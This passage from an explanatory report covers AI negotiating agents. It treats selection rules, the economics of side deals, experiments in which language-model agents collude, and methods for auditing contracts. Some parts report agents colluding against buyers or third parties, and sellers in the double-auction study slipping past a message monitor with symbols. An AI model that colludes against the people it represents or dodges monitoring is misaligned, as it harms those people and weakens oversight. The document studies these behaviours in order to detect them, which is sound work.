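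A negotiator can also gain by withholding a proposal. Suppose the firms use the Nash rule and the record stops at P4. The products are 800 for P3 and 870 for P4, so the rule selects P4, which is worth 88 to the supplier. If the supplier's negotiator then added P6, the rule would select P6 and the supplier would get only 70, so the negotiator does better to withhold it. Once the buyer's negotiator proposes P5, the rule selects P5, which is worth only 63 to the supplier, and proposing P6 raises that to 70. If the deadline arrived before P5 was proposed, the firms would sign P4 and P6 would never appear on the record.

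### Who should choose

A formula gives the same answer every time, and anyone with the scores can check it. But someone has to hold both parties' scores, and Klein and colleagues note that self-interested agents are usually reluctant to reveal theirs to a party they may not be able to trust. A formula also doesn't account for anything the scores leave out, such as the snowboard one Anthropic employee already owned.

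A person might notice the snowboard, but people are worse at judging whether a contract is fair when they see it alone, as the fairness ratings in Anthropic's market suggest. Employees of the two firms also aren't neutral, since the buyer's employee would choose P3 and the supplier's would choose P4. One sensible arrangement is for the formula to propose a contract and for a person at each firm to approve or refuse it, after seeing the other candidates and their own firm's scores for them. The firms should agree beforehand on what happens after a refusal, because otherwise either person could refuse in order to reopen the bargaining.

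A language model could read both the terms and the scores and explain its choice, but the order of the proposals may influence that choice. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which some language-model agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. All the models tested showed a severe bias towards the first proposal they received, and replying quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

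With the same bias, a model choosing for the motor firms would take P3, the first proposal that leaves both better off than no deal. The buyer would get 70 points and the supplier 50 because the buyer's negotiator made the first offer. The bias could be weaker here than in Microsoft's market because the model receives the whole list before choosing, while an agent in that market could buy before the other proposals arrived. The firms can easily test for the bias by giving the model the same candidates in several random orders, without saying who proposed each one. If the choice changes with the order, they should use the formula.

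### What to record

The firms should set the selection rule in writing before the first proposal. Once the proposals are known, someone could make a respectable case for almost any of them, because P4 has the largest sum of gains, P5 the largest minimum gain, P6 the largest product of gains, and P3 came first. Whoever chooses the rule at that point can in effect choose the contract. The written rule should also cover ties, what counts as a party's best gain, and whether refused or withdrawn offers can still be selected.

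The scores and disagreement scores belong in the same file, dated before the talks. During the talks, the platform should log the full terms of every proposal, who made it, when, and whether it was still open when the talks ended. The negotiators shouldn't keep the only copy. The times matter because P8 looks different as an opening demand than it does one minute before the deadline, after the negotiators have got as far as P6.

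The last entry in the log is the reason for the choice, written so that someone else can check it: "P6, largest product of gains, 1,120; next was P5, 1,023." If a person chose, the log should record their name and what they saw. If a model chose, it should record the model's version, its instructions and the order in which it received the candidates, because the order may affect the choice without appearing in the model's explanation. For a mediated negotiation, the log should include every vote, every override and the result of every dice roll. If the firms just signed the last offer, the entry should record that and list the other offers still open then. For P7 under the league's strict procedure, that list would be empty.

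## How side deals and collusion arise

Suppose the motor buyer's negotiator signs P4, worth 45 points to its firm, while P6, worth 58, is still open. This could be a blunder of the kind weaker models often make, or it could be a side deal. Side deals benefit the negotiators only under certain conditions, many of which economists worked out for people in the 1980s.

The standard model of collusion is Jean Tirole's, published in 1986. In an earlier working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), he illustrates it with a factory. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and reports the faults to the owner, who can't judge quality. If the engineer earns a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, and the owner can dock the worker's pay when there are many faults. But if the worker can pay the engineer in secret, the two can split whatever a false report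 saves the worker, so the engineer reports few faults whatever he finds. The owner would then be better off not hiring him. The result is less extreme if the owner can see something else that depends on quality and base the engineer's pay on it.

A firm that delegates its bargaining is in the owner's position, because its negotiator knows better than the firm what the other side would accept. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the case in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring, so the supervisor has nothing to misreport. In the motor talks, a negotiator could receive P6 and hide it from the buyer, or it could agree beforehand to stop looking once it had P4, in which case P6 would never appear in the record.

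### When a side deal pays

Suppose each point is worth $1,000 to either firm and each negotiator's reward is 10% of its party's gain. Moving from P6 to P4 costs the buyer 13 points ($13,000) and its negotiator $1,300. The supplier gains 18 points ($18,000) and its negotiator gains $1,800. If the supplier's negotiator secretly pays the buyer's negotiator any amount between $1,300 and $1,800, both negotiators end up better off than under P6.

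More generally, let $a_B$ and $a_S$ be the negotiators' shares of their parties' gains, $L$ the buyer's loss and $G$ the supplier's gain. Let $E$ be the expected penalty for both negotiators together, which is the chance of discovery times the total penalty. Some payment makes the side deal worthwhile for both if

$$a_S\,G - a_B\,L > E.$$

Here the left side is 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5, so total expected penalties above 0.5 deter the deal. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalties themselves must total more than 5.

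When the two shares are equal, the left side is positive only if the new contract has a larger sum of gains than the old one. P4 is the only recorded proposal with a larger sum than P6 (73 compared with 68). Moving from P6 to P7 would leave the negotiators worse off by 0.8 and 1.5, so no payment between them could make the move worthwhile for both. Someone else would have to pay them more than 2.3 in total, or they would have to gain something outside the motor contract. A simple bribe between the negotiators is therefore a poor explanation of P7.

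The supplier could also compensate the buyer openly. As calculated earlier, P4 with a payment of 15 points from the supplier to the buyer gives the firms gains of 30 and 43, and both prefer this to P6. The negotiators' rewards rise by 0.2 and 0.3, so their total gain is 0.5, the same as from the side deal, but with no risk of a penalty. If their shares are equal and the contract allows such payments, they therefore have no reason to agree secretly to sign P4.

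Secrecy can become attractive when the shares differ. If the buyer's negotiator gets only 5% of its party's gain, P4 costs it 0.65, and the side deal is worth 1.15 to the two negotiators together, compared with 0.4 from the open payment of 15. With a fixed fee, the buyer's negotiator loses nothing by signing P4, so even a tiny bribe is enough. A fixed wage likewise makes Tirole's engineer cheap to bribe, although it keeps him honest when nobody can pay him secretly. With a 14% share, P4 would cost the buyer's negotiator 1.82, more than the supplier's negotiator could offer.

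### What a software agent could be paid with

A software negotiator rarely has an account that could receive $1,500, so a hidden payment to it would usually have to take another form. Most hidden payments between people aren't money either, according to Tirole.

The favour could be a concession in a later negotiation. If the supplier's negotiator bargains softly over next month's motors, the same buyer may recover more than the 13 points it lost, and might have approved the exchange if asked. The favour could instead go to another client, as in the earlier story about P4. An agent that aims for a high average across its clients would accept a loss of 13 for one in return for a gain of 18 for another. If two copies of one agent share a reward, they don't need a favour in return, because whatever one gains counts for both.

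If an agent trained by reinforcement learning is deployed with its policy frozen, a favour can no longer reward it. The condition above then describes what training would have encouraged. If exchanging favours earned the agent more reward in training negotiations, it will tend to exchange favours after deployment. In the haggling experiments of Liu and colleagues, the agents could not learn this because each training episode was independent of the others.

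A language model that gets its goal from written instructions is less predictable. If it is told to "maximise results for our clients", it might trade favours across two contracts to do so, even if no one trained it to.

### Copies with one owner

The Supply Chain Management League (SCML) used to run a collusion contest. Mohammed, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues (2023) give the rules in *Supply Chain Management League (std-collusion)*. Several copies of one team's agent each managed a factory in the same simulation, alongside other programs. The organisers didn't announce the number of copies, and the copies were allowed to work together to corner the market. In the standard track, each team has at most one agent per simulation.

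In 2020 the league scored each factory separately and compared teams by their median score, which rewarded teams for sacrificing a factory. Suppose a team's three factories each earn 10. If one of them sells to the other two at a large loss, the profits might become −40, 20 and 20. The median doubles, although the total falls from 30 to zero. SCML (2021) called this "median-pumping" and stopped it by adding up the finances of all the factories a team controlled.

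M4 won the collusion track in 2021 with a score of 383, and Charlies Agent came second with 87. They also came first and second in the standard track, with 167 and 3, so good trading probably explains part of their success. From 2022, the league therefore scored agents on how much they gained by colluding. It ran a team's agent in three factories together, then in each of the three alone with outside programs in the other two, and subtracted the average solo score from the joint score. The league treated deliberately doing badly in the solo runs as cheating.

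Few teams entered the collusion track. Only two of the 13 agents in the finalists' list from SCML (2022) are entered for it, and the final results give winners for the other two tracks but none for this one. The March 2023 rulebook still describes the track, but the 2025 rulebook cited earlier has only "Standard" in its title, so the collusion track had probably ended by then.

Median-pumping was the closest the league came to sacrificing one party for the others. But one team owned all three factories, so the team that took the loss at one factory also received the gains at the other two. If the factories had belonged to three firms that had hired the same negotiator, one firm would have lost money so that the other two could profit.

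The same could happen between a buyer and a supplier. Suppose one vendor provides the negotiators for both motor firms and has trained them to maximize the sum of the two firms' gains. The negotiators will choose P4 over P6 without exchanging any payment or promise. The buyer would have reason to complain if it had paid for an agent to represent its own interests, but not if both firms had knowingly adopted the utilitarian rule.

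### Favours over repeated deals

Two negotiators with different owners can get a similar result by taking turns. Suppose they meet every month on behalf of various clients. In one month, one of them gives up 1.3 of reward so that the other gains 1.8, and the next month they swap roles. If either fails to return a favour, the other never grants one again. Let $d$ be the weight that a negotiator puts on next month's reward compared with this month's. For the negotiator whose turn it is to give, the arrangement is worth

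$$-1.3 + 1.8d - 1.3d^2 + 1.8d^3 - \dots = \frac{1.8d - 1.3}{1 - d^2}.$$

This is positive when $d$ is above 1.3/1.8, or about 0.72, so even a perfectly patient negotiator needs more than a 72% chance each month that the two will meet again.

Tirole argues that long relationships help people keep such bargains, and he uses this to explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. As evidence, he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their employees and managers found it very hard to get reliable information from them.

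Language models have also proposed taking turns. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes simulated auctions with three sellers and three buyers over eight rounds. In one game, a GPT-4o seller agreed with another seller that it would win one round by asking $70 while the other asked $71, then let the other win the next round. The deal was meant to profit both sellers' sides at the buyers' expense.

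### Agreement in a chat channel

The agents in those auctions could send private messages, and their instructions didn't suggest using them to coordinate. OpenAI's model o3 read the logs and scored each game for illegal conduct from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These percentages depend heavily on how o3 scored illegality, and o3 was also one of the models tested.

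In some games, the agreement was between a buyer and a seller. A Claude Opus 4 seller told a buyer that it would ask $40 if the buyer bid $64, so that they would trade at the midpoint, $52. They did this six times. The arrangement may have been unfair to the other traders, but each agent was pursuing profit for its own side. In a private negotiation, agreeing on $52 would have been an ordinary deal.

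Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In a *double auction*, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. Here the trade price was the midpoint of the two, and Agrawal and colleagues took $90 as the competitive price.

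In the basic set-up, sellers could send each other one message per round. The researchers compared ten sessions with messages to ten without. They also tried two kinds of pressure. For *oversight*, they warned sellers that a monitor was reading their messages, and if the monitor found strong evidence of collusion, it cut all later messages to five characters. For *urgency*, they told sellers in a note from the chief executive that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades and would decommission sellers with poor margins. All sellers in the table ran on GPT-4.1, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

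| Condition | Average trade price | All sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) |
| Messages, oversight | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) |
| Messages, urgency | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) |
| Messages, both pressures | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) |

Messages made sellers more likely to plan together in their private reasoning, and their asking prices became higher and more alike. The effect on trades was weaker. The average price rose by $2.81 to $90.52, which is barely above the competitive price, and the intervals overlap.

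The sellers who could talk also seem to have earned less, so if they were colluding, it does not appear to have raised their profits. They asked for higher prices, and the buyers often refused. Dividing total profit by the average margin gives roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150.

Oversight lowered the price by about $4, and the intervals don't overlap. But the sellers kept trying to coordinate. After the monitor cut their messages to five characters, some sent symbols such as a downward arrow, which could mean "lower your price". Oversight made almost no difference to the price when urgency was added.

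The urgency result is the clearest in the table but the least informative about collusion. The note told each seller that management was tracking its average price, so even a seller acting alone would have had a reason to hold out for more. Agrawal and colleagues mention this possibility. The sellers got $96 per lot but made only about 23 trades per session, so the companies they worked for gained nothing from the higher price.

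Results also depend on which models are negotiating. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced GPT-4.1 as the seller, the average price was $88.63 instead of $91.44, though the intervals again overlap. Both models date from early 2025. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studied whether agents would accept a secret tool for colluding that worked only if both partners accepted it. A single model that refused blocked most of the alliances that other models would have accepted. A side deal between two negotiators also needs both to agree, so a party whose negotiator always refuses is safe from this kind of deal, whichever model the other side uses.

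### Coordination without messages

Simple pricing programs can arrive at high prices without exchanging a word. The best-known demonstration, by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, used *Q-learning*, an old form of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. Two simulated firms with unit costs of 1 repeatedly choose from 15 prices, and each sees what both charged last time. For every pair of past prices $s$ and every new price $p$, a program's table holds an estimate $Q(s,p)$ of long-run profit. After each period, the program updates the estimate for the price it just charged:

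$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program just made, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, and $p'$ is any price it could charge next. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.15, and $\delta$, the weight on future profit, was 0.95. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it also tries random prices, less often as training goes on.

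In an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs settled well above the competitive price of about 1.47. A monopolist would have charged about 1.93. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for one period, the other lowered its price too, and then both returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as a learned punishment that made cheating unprofitable, and their interpretation alarmed competition authorities.

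Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same high prices, about 1.78 on average. They stopped the learning and examined the finished policies. Forcing a program to raise its price set off the same price war as an undercut. Undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best possible way of cheating raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they had stopped trying alternatives.

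When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each program had learned a habit that worked only with its usual partner, much like the private price signals that negotiators trained together could develop. Calvano and colleagues had also swapped partners but let the programs keep learning, and coordination partly recovered after tens of thousands more periods. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), programs that keep exploring enough don't collude, and there is little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices.

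Language models need no such training. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), sellers running on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly and could not send messages. A "patient" seller had written instructions to maximise profit over a long horizon, while a "myopic" one had instructions to consider only the short term.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
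|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient, one frozen Q-learning program | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Prices mostly fall as sellers become less similar or as their number grows. One exception is the pair of unequal models, in which the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Another is that three sellers reached higher prices than two, although they took longer to coordinate.

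A negotiation between two copies of one model with similar instructions resembles the setup in the row with the 22% rise. This kind of coordination should be harder if each party chooses its own vendor and sets its own deadline, but that is a guess, because bargaining over one contract is a different task from setting prices for hundreds of periods.

### From markets to contracts

A price cartel harms customers, who have no agent among the colluding sellers. Each seller's agent tries to raise its own company's profit, so training it to serve its company can also train it to collude. In the motor negotiation, the P4 side deal harms the buyer, whose own negotiator has to sign the contract. If the negotiator's reward is the buyer's gain, training pushes it away from P4. The market experiments show that agents can coordinate, but not that an agent will act against the party it works for.

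They apply more directly when several suppliers compete for one order. If the buyer invites two motor-makers to negotiate, the suppliers' negotiators could agree not to offer the buyer anything better than P4. Both suppliers would profit from this, as sellers do in a cartel.

There is little direct evidence of negotiating agents selling out their own party. None of the experiments described here shows an agent accepting a worse contract for its party in return for a favour. The colluding sellers in the double auction may have cost their companies money, but they gained nothing by it, and bad judgement is enough to explain the loss. The loyalty tests that *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* discusses don't fill this gap, because they focus mainly on leaked secrets, pressure and agents that exceed their authority rather than on bribes. They include *PrincipalBench*, in which the other side uses social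 pressure, and *LoyaltyEval*, which is based on legal rules of loyalty.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. The supplier's negotiator would offer the buyer's negotiator a favour for a different client in return for signing P4, and the researchers would vary the size of the favour. If the buyer's negotiator signs P4 just as often when the favour is worthless, it is probably bargaining badly, but if it refuses small favours and accepts large ones, it is giving up the buyer's points in exchange for the favour.

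## Checking one agreement against the parties' stated interests

Unlike a researcher who bribes a negotiator in an experiment, an auditor usually has only the signed contract and a log of the proposals that led to it. With these and the parties' stated interests, the auditor can work out whether the contract served the parties. Showing that the negotiators colluded is harder and often requires more than one contract.

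### Five conditions for a verdict

The auditor needs a statement of each party's interests that was recorded before the talks and that the negotiators can't change. If a firm describes its interests only after signing, almost any contract can look like a success. Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, consider an observer who sees how people divided sums of money but doesn't know how they valued it. If the disagreement point is fixed and the same for both sides, any record that fits the Nash rule also fits the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) gives a method for checking whether any scores would make a series of observed choices Pareto-efficient. A single contract always passes this check, because each party might have wanted exactly what it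 got.

The negotiators' messages are a poor substitute for the file. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) counts how often agents misstate their valuations in messages to their own advantage, which is possible only because the researchers wrote the true valuations themselves. Messages reveal little even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over five terms and then asked them what the other side wanted. The negotiators identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 53.8% for models that had only read the transcript. The negotiators' estimates of the other side's lowest acceptable score were wrong by about 23 points out of 100. In the motor example, an error of that size could raise the estimate of the buyer's disagreement score from 30 to 53, so P7, worth 50 to the buyer, would look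 worse than no deal.

Interests can also change during the talks, so every version of a party's interests in the file needs a date. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* has a separate category of breach for agreements that satisfy a party's original limit but not its updated one.

The auditor also needs a list of the available contracts, or a way to search them, because the only way to prove that a better contract existed is to find one. Li and colleagues' contracts had five terms with five settings each, so a computer can score all 3,125 possible contracts. A contract with 100 yes-or-no clauses has about 10³⁰ versions, which is too many to score. A search may still find a better one, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

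Contracts written in ordinary prose are even harder to check. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had language models negotiate supply contracts in free text. Another model translated the results into prices, delivery and payment schedules, and a few kinds of fallback clause, such as a deduction for late goods. Some contracts with fallback clauses were better for both sides than any possible contract without them, but the models didn't include these clauses unless prompted. An auditor who considers contracts with fallback clauses will therefore judge many deals inefficient that would look efficient if compared only with contracts without them.

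A better contract means little without a reference for honest bargaining, because honest negotiators also miss good contracts. Sajja and Zimmermann use two references. In one, both sides reveal everything, and one side picks the contract that is best for itself while giving the other a set minimum. This gives an upper limit that real negotiators with private information usually can't reach. In the other, each side keeps its information private and lowers its target as the deadline approaches:

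$$\text{target}(t) = m + (s - m)\left(1 - (t/T)^{1/\beta}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the opening target, $m$ is the score with no deal, $T$ is the deadline, and $\beta$ sets how early the concessions come. With $s = 90$, $m = 30$ and $\beta = 1$, the motor buyer's target is 60 halfway to the deadline and 45 at three-quarters of the way. Such a negotiator accepts any offer that meets its target, and otherwise makes a proposal worth about as much as the target. Like a negotiator with the next-proposal rule described earlier, it would never answer P6 with P7.

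Language models often do worse than this simple program, so falling short of it isn't suspicious in itself. The calculated equilibrium that Liang and Xu used is an even stricter standard. The best comparison is the same model's results in tests with the same instructions and similar contracts.

The next condition is that the auditor knows which coalition to check, or has a list of possible ones short enough to check. Two negotiators can form only one coalition, but six can form 57 groups of two or more, and twenty can form over a million. An auditor who checks every group and reports the most suspicious will always report one, even if all the negotiators are honest. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes experiments with committees of language models that included groups coordinating privately for honest reasons. A method that also flags those groups is only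 detecting private conversation.

Finally, the auditor has to see all the terms and transfers. A secret payment can make a bad contract attractive to a negotiator, but a hidden term can also make an honest contract look bad. For example, the buyer may have accepted P7 because the supplier gave it a discount on an unrelated order. The auditor also needs to know what happened after signing, because a contract that looks like P6 on paper can turn out much worse for one firm if the other breaks it. In Sajja and Zimmermann's experiments, customers running on GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games against a supplier that kept to it, usually by withholding the last payment once all the goods had arrived.

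### Four tests

The auditor can start by checking whether each negotiator respected its party's limits, since this test needs the least information. These limits include any on the negotiator's authority, such as an instruction to ask before signing certain contracts. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* counts signing such a contract without approval as a breach, even at an acceptable price.

The auditor next checks whether the contract leaves either party below its disagreement point. P1 and P2 fail this check. A failure gives the party a good reason to complain, but it is weak evidence of collusion. Sajja and Zimmermann tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in 162 negotiations, and 15.1% of the resulting contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. Most of these contracts came from settings with high uncertainty about prices, spoilage and lost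 deliveries. In the hardest setting, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

The auditor then looks for an available contract that is better for both parties. P7 fails because P5 and P6 are each better for both firms.

The last test is for harm to third parties without an acceptable explanation. Suppose P6 with the cheaper bearing scores 60 for the buyer and 74 for the supplier. It passes the other three tests, although the building owners will pay for repairs. If the auditor counts this version as an available contract, ordinary P6 fails, because both firms could have scored higher at the owners' expense. The auditor should therefore remove contracts that cause unacceptable harm to third parties before looking for better ones. Some harm has an acceptable explanation. For example, the building owners may have chosen the cheaper bearing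 themselves to save money.

### Avoidable loss

The test for a better contract becomes more useful if it also measures how much better that contract is. A party's *avoidable loss* is the most it could add to its score without lowering the other party's. If the firms sign contract $c$, the buyer's avoidable loss is

$$\ell_B(c) = \max\{\,u_B(c') - u_B(c) \;:\; u_S(c') \ge u_S(c)\,\},$$

where $c'$ is any available contract, including $c$ itself, and $u_B$ and $u_S$ are the buyer's and supplier's scores. The supplier's avoidable loss is the same with the roles swapped. If both are zero, the contract is Pareto-efficient.

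For P7, the buyer's avoidable loss is 11 points, because P5 would give it 61 instead of 50 without hurting the supplier. The supplier's avoidable loss is 15 points, because P6 would give it 70 instead of 55 without hurting the buyer. The firms couldn't recover both losses at once, because P5 and P6 are different contracts.

The 11 points also overstate what the buyer's negotiator could have won alone. It had already proposed P5, and the supplier's negotiator had answered with P6. Its regret is 8 points. Regret is lower here because it holds the other side's moves fixed, while avoidable loss measures what the two negotiators could have done together.

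People looked for better contracts after reaching a deal long before software negotiators existed. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes Howard Raiffa's "post-settlement settlement", in which parties who have just agreed check whether they can improve the agreement. Firms that did this after agreeing to P7 could switch to P6.

The result depends heavily on which contracts count as available. The table gives the buyer's avoidable loss, then the supplier's, for three sets of contracts. The middle column adds the earlier contract with weekly deliveries and a shared production schedule, which scores 64 for the buyer and 76 for the supplier. The last column starts from the seven recorded proposals and lets either firm pay the other any amount, with each point worth $1,000 to both.

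| Signed contract | Seven recorded proposals | With weekly deliveries added | With payments between the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| P5 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 13 | 9 / 9 |
| P6 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 5 / 5 |
| P7 | 11 / 15 | 14 / 21 | 28 / 28 |

P4 scores zero in every column, even if the supplier's negotiator paid a bribe for it. Moving from P4 to P6 would give the buyer 13 points, but the supplier would lose 18, so P6 isn't better for both firms. If payments are allowed, P4 is the only contract in the table without an avoidable loss because it has the largest total, which is also why a bribe for it can be profitable. Avoidable loss measures waste, so it doesn't detect a side deal that only moves value from one party to the other.

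Other checks can catch P4 in some cases. If P6 was still open when the buyer's negotiator signed, signing P4 has a regret of 13 points. If the firms had agreed in writing to use the Nash rule, P4 is the wrong choice, because that rule selects P6. If the buyer had required approval for anything below 50 points, its negotiator would have needed approval to sign P4. But if P6 never reached the record and P4 was within the negotiator's authority, this contract alone contains no evidence of a bribe. An auditor would then have to look at how the same negotiators behaved across many deals.

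### Innocent explanations of P7

The simplest explanation of P7 is that the negotiators were bad at bargaining. Li and colleagues measured how common this is in 40 invented scenarios, some of them supplier contracts, and calculated exactly which contracts were Pareto-efficient. The models reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but only 0.7% of the agreements were efficient, and on average the two sides missed 20.5% of the total value available. One term in each scenario had a setting that was best for both sides, and the models failed to choose it in 76.6% of their agreements.

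A contract drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would have been efficient 1.1% of the time and missed 24.1% of the value. The models therefore lost slightly less value than a random choice would have, but they were no better at finding efficient contracts. Lying didn't explain much of the lost value. The average loss was 19.5% when agents were instructed to be truthful and 21.6% when misrepresentation was allowed, a difference that could be due to chance.

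Other tests have found higher efficiency. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), the best model, a version of Claude, reached efficient contracts 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5% of the time, although that paper also counts contracts that are close to efficient. In *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that people also commonly reach agreements that are worse for both sides than another available one.

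At these rates, an inefficient contract is weak evidence of collusion. Suppose colluding negotiators always sign inefficient contracts and honest ones do so 79% of the time, roughly the rate for the Claude model. Finding one then multiplies the odds of collusion by 1/0.79, or about 1.3. If the honest rate is 99.3%, as in Li and colleagues' study, the odds hardly change. If it were only 5%, the odds would rise twentyfold. The size of the loss may be more informative than its presence, but the auditor would still need to know how large the losses are when negotiators are honest.

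P7 fits the mistake of passing over a good offer and later accepting a worse one. Sajja and Zimmermann compared final contracts with earlier feasible offers and found that their models often did this, more consistently as suppliers than as customers.

A deadline could explain why the supplier's negotiator accepted P7. If only one contract can be open at a time and the talks are about to end, it should accept, because it gains 25 points by doing so and might gain nothing by refusing. A deadline doesn't explain why the buyer's negotiator proposed P7 after receiving P6. The buyer's negotiator may have composed P7 before P6 arrived, in which case the times in the log would show the overlap.

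The buyer may also have misstated its interests. According to its file, delivery in one week is worth 26 points, only 4 more than delivery in three weeks. Suppose its production line was about to stop and fast delivery was really worth 40. P7 would then score 64 for the buyer instead of 50, more than P5 or P6 (assuming P5 doesn't offer one-week delivery too), and the avoidable loss would disappear. To check this, the auditor could ask the production manager how urgent the order was, and do so before revealing which contract the firm signed, because afterwards everyone has a reason to remember the order as urgent.

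### Measuring who gains from coordination

When more than two agents are involved, an auditor can measure the parties' avoidable loss and also check whether a suspected coalition did better than the rest. *Colosseum* gives a way to measure the difference in teams of language-model agents that are supposed to cooperate. In one of its tasks, each agent is an engineer who picks one piece of work from a shared list, and the team loses points when two agents pick the same one. In others, agents schedule meetings or move patients and supplies around hospitals. The agents exchange messages before acting.

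The *nominal objective* is the joint score the team is supposed to maximise. *Colosseum* defines a coalition as collusive if its actions push this score at least a chosen amount below a reference score. The reference is the best possible score or, in practice, the score the team gets under normal conditions. The comparison with normal conditions is important because a clumsy coalition could meet this definition without intending harm.

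*Colosseum* calculates regret separately for each agent from that agent's own reward, so an agent that earned 0.60 but could have earned 0.90 from another task has a regret of 0.30. The *coalition advantage* is the mean regret of the outsiders minus the mean regret of the coalition. Suppose two outsiders have regrets of 0.30 and 0.40, and two coalition members have regrets of 0.05 and 0.10. The advantage is

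$$\frac{0.30 + 0.40}{2} - \frac{0.05 + 0.10}{2} = 0.35 - 0.075 = 0.275.$$

A positive number means that the coalition members came closer to their best available choices than the outsiders did. They may have colluded or just chosen better. The measure can also miss harm. If the coalition takes all the good tasks and an outsider picks the best of what remains, the outsider's regret is zero, even though it would have earned far more without the coalition.

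### Giving two agents a private channel

*Colosseum*'s main experiment tests whether agents collude when they can talk privately. In the control runs, all agents share one public channel. In the unprompted runs, two agents chosen at random also get a private channel, with the same task instructions and no hint that they should collude. In the prompted runs, the instructions also tell the pair to maximise their combined reward. GPT-5.4 rates the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, averaged over three sets of questions. The table shows how many of the 19 models changed compared with the control.

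| Change from control | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose at all | 57.89% (11 models) | 78.95% (15 models) |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 10.53% (2 models) | 78.95% (15 models) |

The figure of 57.89% looks alarming but is close to what chance would produce. If each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of 11 or more rises among 19 models would be

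$$\sum_{k=11}^{19} \binom{19}{k} \frac{1}{2^{19}} \approx 0.32.$$

If the private channel had no effect, this would still happen about a third of the time. Fifteen or more rises would happen only about 1% of the time, so the prompted result is much harder to attribute to chance.

The significance tests in the paper's appendix are consistent with this. Without prompting, the coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the true change could easily be zero or negative. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, pairs instructed to collude had an average advantage of 3.80. The collusion rating rose by 0.51 without prompting (interval 0.35 to 0.71), and this rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

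The main text of *Colosseum* nevertheless associates the unprompted runs with "hidden" collusion, meaning gains without suspicious messages. This is because it counts any rise in advantage but counts a rise in the rating only if it reaches a full point. The appendix instead describes the unprompted behaviour as mainly attempted collusion that appears in messages, and the averages support that description.

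Even "attempted collusion" may be too strong. On one of the rating scales, a 1 means very weak hints and a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so an average rise of half a point could come from harmless planning. A manager would probably welcome the paper's example of an unprompted private message, in which one agent claims a poster task that suits its skills and suggests that the other take different work to avoid duplication.

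One model did show a gain in its actions. The researchers extended the test of GPT-4.1-mini from 10 random set-ups to 50, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model because its advantage had already risen sharply in the first test, and they call the result exploratory. With 19 models to choose from, we would expect about one to pass a 5% test by chance.

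GPT-5.4's ratings are reasonably reliable. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts without knowing which condition they came from, and GPT-5.4 agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual person did. Agreement was strongest on whether collusion occurred. The people also agreed less with one another on the more specific questions about influencing or deceiving other agents.

### Reading messages and outcomes together

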